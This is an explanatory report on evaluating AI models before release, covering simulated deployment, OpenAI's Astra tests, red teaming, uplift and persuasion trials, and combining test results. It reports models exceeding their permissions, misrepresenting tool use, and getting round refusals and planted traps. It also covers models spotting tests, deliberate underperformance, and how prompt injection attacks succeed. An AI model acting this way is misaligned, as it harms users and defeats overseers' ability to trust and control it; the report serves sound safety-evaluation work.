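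Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. Another model imitates the responses of their tools to keep them away from live systems. In one experiment with coding agents, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from the date of that session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

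Models are also less likely to identify replayed conversations as tests, at least in the easiest case, where a model continues conversations it conducted earlier. In that case, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones. But a new model continues conversations written by its predecessor, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain even after another model rewrites the last nine messages.

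### Forecasts compared with what happened

Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates with behaviour after release for three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The first two comparisons were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April. By then the model was public, but the team had not yet looked at the results. Some of the revised forecasts were very good and others were badly wrong:

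| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was about 21 times too low. It predicted a lower rate than GPT-5.2's, but the rate tripled. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate.

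In the study's headline result, simulation correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. The 13 cases cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 changes in disallowed content, simulation was right 20 times and the existing tests 16 times.

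Simulation was more accurate than a baseline that assumed no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. The forecasts made before release did not beat that baseline either. Simulation helped more when rates changed a lot, and it detected the tripling of false claims about tools, which the baseline would have missed. A developer can reasonably treat a large predicted increase as a reason to investigate before release, but a predicted decrease is not enough to clear a model.

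Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering won't remove the limit on detecting rare events, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about one case in 200,000 messages.

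### Astra in simulated coding work

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every task, and an automated monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. For example, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

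Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags were independent, the 95% range for the reduction would be about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Minor flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

Some of the drop may come from the measurement. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Excluding the tasks where either model mentioned this gave a similar reduction, of about 57%, but that doesn't exclude any tasks where Astra suspected a test without writing it down. OpenAI gives more weight to a check in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. The judge was Sol, so the check doesn't establish whether Astra could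 recognise the simulation. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's is less likely to reveal misconduct, although blatant actions should still be visible without it.

### Tests with a forbidden shortcut

Ordinary work seldom presents a strong temptation, so a team may have to create one. It picks a task that the model will probably fail, then plants an easier way to get the answer somewhere the model has no permission to go. Using the shortcut should take enough effort that nobody could mistake it for an accident. At least one model should take the shortcut, to confirm that the test can detect failures.

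OpenAI built such a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking test those agents had been attempting, and placed a second copy of the hidden answer in the surrounding infrastructure. According to OpenAI, Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Both models ran without the protections that users' versions have. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of runs, so in nearly every run it failed but still did not go after the forbidden targets.

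OpenAI built two related tests after Astra's training ended, and these gave less uniform results. When a reviewing program refused permission for an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. All these results are from launch, and OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September.

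### What the counts can show

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. Critics object that counts from everyday tasks measure everyday carelessness and can't show what a model would do in a rare, high-stakes situation, such as a chance to disable its own monitoring when it expects nobody to notice. The simulation produced no level 4 flags, which would indicate that an action was part of a broader harmful plan. But zero in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000, even if the monitor catches every such action.

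The critics also distrust Astra's perfect score in the shortcut test. A model that respects limits would leave the planted answer alone, but so would one that detected the trap. This objection can go too far, since a test is useless if every possible result counts against the model. Some evidence also favours Astra. Its reasoning about the test was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol's reasoning also included speculation about the trap, yet Sol often tried to take the planted answer anyway. However, this evidence is reliable only to the extent that Astra's written reasoning includes what it detects.

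OpenAI conceded much of this on 9 September, six days after release. It added to the system card that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings", because the test used only two planted services and unusually hard problems. It still says that improvements across many tests, several of them unlike anything in training, are some evidence that the better behaviour carries over to new situations.

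Another result in the same system card shows how narrowly the zero applies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. This suggests that Astra's restraint depends heavily on how clearly its instructions state the limits.

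Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are simulated, the 60 attacks overstate the danger. But in real incidents, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. The institute was still testing how much believing the environment was fake influenced Astra's actions when OpenAI published the findings.

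## Running a manual evaluation with experts or trial participants

A manual evaluation can be expert red teaming, an uplift trial or an expert-led assessment, in which specialists judge whether what the model can do would matter outside the test. A team has to decide which it needs before recruiting, because each needs different people. Someone good at tricking chatbots may know nothing about virology, and a virologist can't take part in a trial as a novice.

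### Expert red teaming

Recruitment starts from the threat scenarios. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who or what would cause it and who would suffer. The hypothesis indicates whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, experience with misleading images and biased portrayals mattered more. Testers should also differ in age, country and language, since someone who reads only English won't notice a usable threat written in Hindi.

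Employees usually start the testing because they know how the company built the model and which early results looked worrying. They may have to do all the work if legal restrictions or trade secrets keep outsiders away from the model. Otherwise, outside experts join them and suggest areas to test that the staff had not considered.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" model for testing what a model can do, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, including harmful ones. The same testers can use this version first and then try to get the same results from the version with all its safeguards. The second round is a harder test of the safeguards because the testers already know exactly what to ask for. Each test record should include the exact model version, because a finding may no longer apply once the developer updates the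 system.

The interface also affects what testers find. An API lets them run an attack hundreds of times with a script, while the finished product shows them what users will experience. OpenAI has built platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side, so that a tester can see whether a bad answer was a one-off.

An open brief lets testers explore freely and suits a model with new abilities. A directed brief specifies the threat, the area to test and the form of the results, and suits a risk the developer already understands. With either brief, testers need to know the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards and how to record what they find. If a team wants both kinds of testing, it makes sense to start with the open brief, because people who have read a list of suspected faults tend to look for those.

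Ahmad and colleagues recommend no fixed number of hours, so a team needs its own rule for when to stop testing. It can borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find. If testers have recorded 80 failures, and 12 of them are of kinds seen only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly 12 in 80, or 15%. This estimate assumes that testers carry on as before. A new tester with different skills may find several new kinds in a day, so the team should bring in at least one before it stops.

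Testers should log failed attempts as well as successful ones, because ten successful attacks in 20 attempts suggest a much weaker safeguard than ten in 2,000. When the model is an agent, the log has to include its tool calls and the files it changed, since the harmful step may not appear in the conversation.

Testers can rate severity as low, medium or high, or on a numbered scale, but each level needs a definition. For phishing, "low" might mean advice found on any fraud-awareness page, "medium" a message that needs rewriting, and "high" a message that an amateur could send unchanged. Two people should rate each serious finding separately. If they disagree, each should write down who they think the attacker is and what that person would still have to do. Often one has imagined a beginner and the other a professional, and they can resolve this by checking which attacker the threat scenario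 describes. If they still disagree, the team can keep both ratings and act on the higher one until it learns more.

Outside testers and the developer may also disagree about what counts as acceptable, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The developer has the final say on its own rules. An employee who lowers an outsider's rating should record the reason, so that whoever makes the release decision can see both views.

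Manual testing can harm testers, who spend hours thinking like attackers and reading abusive material. This is hardest on testers from the groups the abuse targets. Ahmad and colleagues call for informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. A team can also let testers drop a topic without losing pay. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says no payment depends on the results.

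Testers may find a working jailbreak, a way past the model's refusals, that could help criminals if it leaked, so only people who need the details should have them. Testers may also gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business by using a model before their rivals can.

Ahmad and colleagues admit that this kind of red teaming is expensive and that smaller organisations may not manage it at scale. Hiring 20 experts for 15 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $30,000, not including analysis of the results. They also expect the work to become harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to judge how dangerous an answer is.

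### Expert-led assessment

OpenAI distinguishes red teaming, which tests particular safeguards, from what it calls subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists try the model on realistic work. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to try complete biological scenarios of their own. The experts scored how much the model could help a novice and an expert like themselves. They also noted where it gave material help with a particular step and where it only summarised existing knowledge.

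The main advantage of using specialists over a fixed set of questions is that they can adapt their questions to the model's answers. A biologist might ask for a protocol, notice that it skips a difficult step, and ask about that step. If the model answers well, the biologist can describe an experiment that went wrong and see whether the model finds the cause. The biologist then judges whether the exchange would have saved someone weeks in a laboratory or only repeated what is in a textbook. To make this judgement easier to check, the team should ask the biologist for the reasons behind it, the exact passages that would help, and the obstacles that would remain.

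Experts can say fairly directly whether a model helped them. Their scores for how much it would help novices are predictions, which can be badly wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a survey in which subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast the results of a laboratory trial with novices. They predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively. A high score from an expert panel is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, or to add safeguards if there is no time for one, but it can't establish how much novices would gain.

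### The uplift trial as an experiment

In an uplift trial, the comparison group works without the model but should have whatever an attacker would otherwise use, normally the internet with AI tools blocked. Evaluators must assign participants to groups at random. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might all choose the model, and the effect of their motivation would look like an effect of the model.

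The researchers also have to choose, before the trial starts, which outcome they will judge the model by, and preferably register it publicly. A trial can produce dozens of measurements, and if researchers compare a useless model with the internet on 20 unrelated outcomes, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The people who assess participants' work should not know who had the model, although the participants themselves will.

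The number of participants depends on how often people succeed without the model and how large an effect the trial should be able to detect. If *p* is the success rate without the model and *q* the rate with it, an approximate formula is:

people per group = 8.6 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

The 8.6 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement. Applied to figures from the laboratory trial, the formula shows how quickly the numbers grow when success is rare:

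| Assumption | Without the model | With the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | About 72 |
| The forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | About 115 |
| Actual rate without the model, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | About 350 |
| Actual rate without the model, raised 1.4-fold | 6.6% | 9.2% | About 1,800 |

A small pilot is worth running before the real trial. If almost nobody in the pilot succeeds at the whole task, the researchers can make it easier, allow more time or choose an earlier step as the main outcome.

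### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. All of them received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only.

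Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and an amount of RNA. The researchers gave no instructions for the experiments, so participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

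The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help a novice, not how well the released products would have blocked that help. Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples from both groups, so the staff who assessed them could not tell who had made each one.

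Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to models more than doubling it. One more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal.

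The researchers had planned for far more successes. At the success rates they observed, a model that doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time, and a model that tripled the odds would have done so 73% of the time. The trial gives no evidence of a large effect on the whole sequence, and it could easily have missed a moderate one.

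Single tasks provided more data. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference just short of significance (*P* = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison is less reliable because access to a model may have influenced who kept attending.

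Hong and colleagues had not planned to combine the results of all five tasks, but did so after seeing how few people had finished. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people, they estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. The figure applies to a single task, with the materials and equipment already in the room, so it doesn't mean that a novice is 1.4 times as likely to make a virus.

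People with language models also got further before they stopped. Their group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. If the trial had lasted longer, some of them might have finished tasks they had started. A developer can reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but not that the models gave no help.

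### Why benchmark scores suggested more

The same generation of models looked far more dangerous in written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong, the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22%, while newer models scored 55% to 61%. Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for how well they scored on this and similar tests.

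Language models also helped novices substantially with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices used several of the same models as those in the laboratory trial. But the models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. On the virology test, novices with models averaged only 28%.

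The two trials measure different things, so their ratios are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues also had only ten people for the written tasks, who alternated between working with and without models, and 47 for the programming tasks. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in computer work and such a small one in the laboratory.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Novices may also have asked poor questions or failed to notice bad answers. Of the novices with access to a model, 40% never uploaded a picture to it.

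Another explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials for the DNA task as having asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method of joining the pieces. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if measured against the original 56.

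Choosing the pieces requires no manual skill, so a better model could have prevented many of these failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They concede that people with the wrong pieces might have failed later anyway. Even so, their findings make it risky to rely on the 2025 result for a current model. Novices' lack of practical skill may remain a safeguard for some time, but a developer can't count on the model's errors as one.

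### Persuasion experiments

When the harm is changing people's minds, evaluators measure it by participants' reactions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They first published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A program then randomly connected each person to an AI system or a human arguing for the proposal, or to a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Participants weren't told which of these they were talking to. After a written conversation of about 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. The neutral chats show how much the ratings would have moved without any persuasion.

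The human persuaders were stronger opponents than a random sample would have been. Some had won places through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
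| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each of the AI's leads has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. In the second experiment, debaters who had practised against the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters' own, its lead disappeared. Without these limits, it had written almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. A trial should therefore use the interface that the developer intends to release, because a limit on message length or speed could change the result.

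The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of the AI or the human persuaders on donations. A developer that tested people only at the end of the conversation would overstate the lasting effect of a single conversation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

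Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation. This kind of trial can measure how persuasive a model is, but the team has to check the facts separately, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with software.

The design compares AI with human persuaders, which shows whether a campaign could replace skilled staff with AI. For a release decision, it is often more useful to compare the new model with the one already available. A developer could do this on the same platform by replacing the human persuaders with the older model.

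### Old models, small groups and results that are hard to repeat

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Two new models came out during the trial and the researchers gave them to the participants, so the set of models being tested changed partway through. A developer that releases a model every few months can't wait for a study like this before each release.

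A shorter trial can compare models directly. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. METR calls this a pilot, so the method deserves more attention than the result. The method suits staged release because it measures what a new model adds beyond one that people can already use.

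The team can also use records from an old trial to test a new model. They can give it the questions that novices asked and have specialists check whether its answers repeat the mistakes that held the novices back. This can't show what the novices would have done with better answers, but it takes days instead of months.

Groups are small partly because each participant can take a lot of time. A participant in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could spend 156 hours on it, while a conversation about policy in Hackenburg and colleagues' study took a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues could therefore include enough people to measure differences of a few points, but Hong and colleagues could not rule out a doubling.

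Recruiting more participants won't help if they are too unlike the people in the threat scenario. The participants in the laboratory trial were mostly students recruited around Boston, and they were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker might work harder, for longer, and with more practice at using models. In the persuasion experiments, paid volunteers from an online panel talked to strangers. They might trust a friend more than a stranger, or ignore an unwanted message from a machine. A report on any such trial should describe the participants and these differences.

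Researchers can't repeat a trial exactly, because the same people will have learned from the first attempt and new people will bring different skills. Studies of the same question sometimes conflict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that one study found messages significantly more persuasive when they were tailored to the reader's psychology, while another found only small effects.

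If a red team finds fewer faults in a new model than a different team found in the old one, the new model may be safer or the second team may be weaker. To find out which, the developer can have the same testers attack both models in random order, without telling them which is which, and give them equal time on each.

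## Combining automated and manual results into one judgement

A team that has tested a model both manually and with automated tools must reach one judgement about each risk. How it should combine the results depends largely on whether the two methods miss the same problems. Several studies have tried both on the same targets, but their findings differ, partly because "automated" can mean anything from a stored list of prompts to a model trained specifically to attack other models.

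### People and software on the same targets

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a free website where users try to make protected language models reveal secrets. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. All the researchers worked at Dreadnode, which runs the site.

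Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often only a few users had automated. On one challenge, nine of the roughly 16 users who automated succeeded, while none of the roughly 17 who worked by hand did. On another, users who worked by hand had the higher success rate, 41% against 25%, but only about four users had automated.

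Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits challenges where a systematic search helps, and that people sometimes do better when a challenge needs an imaginative leap. In one of their examples, a user's script succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another, a user working by hand succeeded on the 12th attempt with an ingenious request.

The evidence on speed is weaker. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, which the paper describes as a 5.2-fold difference, although the ratio is nearly eight. The paper also gives a manual solving time for a challenge that nobody solved by hand, according to its table. In any case, few people would write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the quick solutions were bound to be mostly manual.

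The gap in success rates has several possible explanations besides automation. Users chose their own method, and those who could write a program may have been better attackers. They were also more persistent, averaging 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual one. One labelling rule classed sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who tried twice and left would normally count as a manual failure. But users were more likely to automate hard challenges, which would have lowered the overall automated rate. The study compares people who used programs with people who didn't, so it can't show what software would achieve without a skilled user.

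Mulla and colleagues sensibly recommend having people think of promising attacks and software try the variations, but their figures don't directly support this. Users who relied on automation alone succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work, though some of those who combined them probably switched methods because they were stuck.

A more recent comparison favours automated testing much more strongly. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI describes a model it trained to carry out prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. GPT‑Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own copy of a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and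 colleagues, 2026) reports that in the competition itself, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time.

GPT-Red had advantages that a human tester would not normally have. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest later-stage training runs. It could also try out drafts on the target before submitting an attack, and during training it sometimes saw the target's complete record of work. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the human testers when it submitted a single attack and outperformed them when it could query the target first. Access to the target therefore accounts for part of the gap between GPT-Red and the human testers, and training accounts for more of it. All these figures are OpenAI's measurements of its own tool.

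Weaker attack software gives the opposite result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition, run for the study, in which more than 500 participants took part. People succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of stored attacks succeeded in none.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest picture of what automated and manual testing each miss, although its target was a university's computer network rather than an AI model. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws among about 8,000 machines. They also ran several AI agents on the same network, including two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, and counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

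The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid flaws in 11 reports. The professionals were more accurate, with about 69 valid reports out of 71, and together they found 49 different flaws. Most of those flaws were each reported by only one or two people, so the ten professionals together found far more than the best of them did alone.

Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that an attacker could reach through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS missed it because it worked through text commands and handled such interfaces badly. On an older server, the professionals gave up when their browsers refused to open its outdated page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four at least once, which suggests that it could exploit these flaws but had trouble noticing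 them.

The study was too small for reliable statistical tests, and some of the agents failed for reasons unrelated to skill. Two refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal. The often-quoted saving, $18 an hour for an agent compared with $60 for a professional, applies to the weaker version of ARTEMIS, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

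Instructions can also bias a comparison. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that human testers tend to get long briefs about a particular field, while agents more often get general instructions to look for harm, so a difference in results might come from the brief. A team comparing its own human testers and agents should give both the same target, goal, time and access, and have someone judge whether each finding is valid without knowing its source. The team also has to define success itself, since *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard measure.

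### Three ways to combine the methods

The cheapest arrangement is to screen every version automatically and send specialists only the results near a threshold. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) puts the cost of an automated attack at roughly $0.30 to $0.60 a run. A team can therefore afford 100 runs and report a success rate with a margin of error, whereas a single manual test gives one result. Automated screening suits models that are updated often and tests that cover many topics.

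The team should define "close to a threshold" as a number. For example, if the threshold is 60%, the margin of error is 8 points, and extra elicitation has raised earlier models' scores by up to 10 points, the team should refer any model that scores above 42% to specialists. The specialists should also examine some models that score lower, to check whether the automated screen misses risks.

Running both methods in parallel takes more expert time, because specialists examine the model whatever its automated score. It suits severe risks, new kinds of capability and major releases, where missing a problem would be much worse than wasting some of that time. The specialists should finish their first report before they see the automated results. If they know the model scored badly, they may stop looking sooner, which makes the two methods more likely to miss the same things.

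People can also find problems that software then checks for in every later version. These regression tests are good at keeping old problems from returning. OpenAI, for example, used them to check Astra against the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods. Regression tests are poor at finding new problems, and their scores mean little once the developer has trained the model on the stored failures. The team therefore also needs new variants of those failures and people who keep looking for other weaknesses.

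Most developers will need all three arrangements, with screening and regression tests on every version and parallel testing for the most serious risks at major releases.

### How the errors combine

Suppose that, out of 100 serious problems, an automated test misses 20 and a manual test misses 30. If the errors are independent, the manual test misses 30% of the 20 that the automated test missed, so both miss six. If the two methods tend to miss the same problems, all 20 could be among the 30 that the manual test misses, and adding the manual test would catch nothing new.

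A team that acts on an alarm from either test will get more false alarms than it would from one test alone. If the automated test raises an alarm on 10% of harmless cases and the manual test on 5%, and their errors are independent, 85.5% of those cases (0.90 × 0.95) will trigger no alarm. The team will act on the other 14.5%.

It could instead act only when both methods raise an alarm. This is roughly what happens when specialists can dismiss cases the screen has flagged but never see the others.

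| Rule | Problems missed, independent errors | Problems missed, shared blind spots | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test alone | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Manual test alone | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Act on either alarm | 6% | 20% | 14.5% |
| Act only if both raise an alarm | 44% | 30% | 0.5% |

Acting only when both the automated and manual tests flag a problem saves a lot of work, but it misses 44% of serious problems, more than either test misses alone. A team that runs the automated test first can miss fewer by setting a low threshold for referring results to specialists. The automated test then misses very few problems, and the specialists deal with the extra false alarms.

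Acting on an alarm from either the automated or the manual tests is safer, as long as the alarm leads to an investigation and not straight to cancelling the release. If 50 of 1,000 cases are serious, this rule catches 47 of them but also flags about 138 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms are real.

Assuming that the two tests' errors are independent is usually too optimistic, even when the two teams never talk to each other, because some problems are harder for everybody to find. Suppose that half the problems are obvious and half are subtle. The automated test misses 5% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones, and the manual test misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. Even if the errors are independent within each half, 0.5% of the obvious problems and 17.5% of the subtle ones get past both tests. That is 9% of all problems, rather than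 the 6% expected if the errors were independent overall.

Other blind spots come from decisions that affect both tests. If the threat scenario leaves out an attacker, both tests will too. If both teams receive a version of the model that refuses too much, both will underestimate what the model can do. A model that deliberately underperforms may do so in both automated and manual tests.

The overlap between the automated and manual findings gives a rough idea of how many problems both tests missed. If the automated test finds 40 problems, the manual one finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28, or 50. The two lists contain 47 different problems, so about three are missing. The estimate is too low when the two tests tend to miss the same problems. If all 35 manual findings are also among the automated test's 40, the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 35, or 40, and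 nothing seems to be missing, even if both tests missed ten more problems.

Planting known faults is more reliable, because the team knows how many there are. It can train a hidden unwanted behaviour into a copy of the model, or leave a gap in a copy of a filter, and see who finds the fault. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a planted objective. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. To measure the overlap between human and automated testers, a developer has to keep planting new faults, including subtle ones.

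### How OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber capability

Between 7 August and 1 September 2026, OpenAI went from suspecting to concluding that GPT-6 Astra had reached its top level of cyber capability. The evidence came from automated tests and expert-led work.

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

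On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. These results did not establish that Astra met either condition, but they gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its controls while it collected more evidence. If OpenAI had required proof first, a possibly Critical model would have stayed under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

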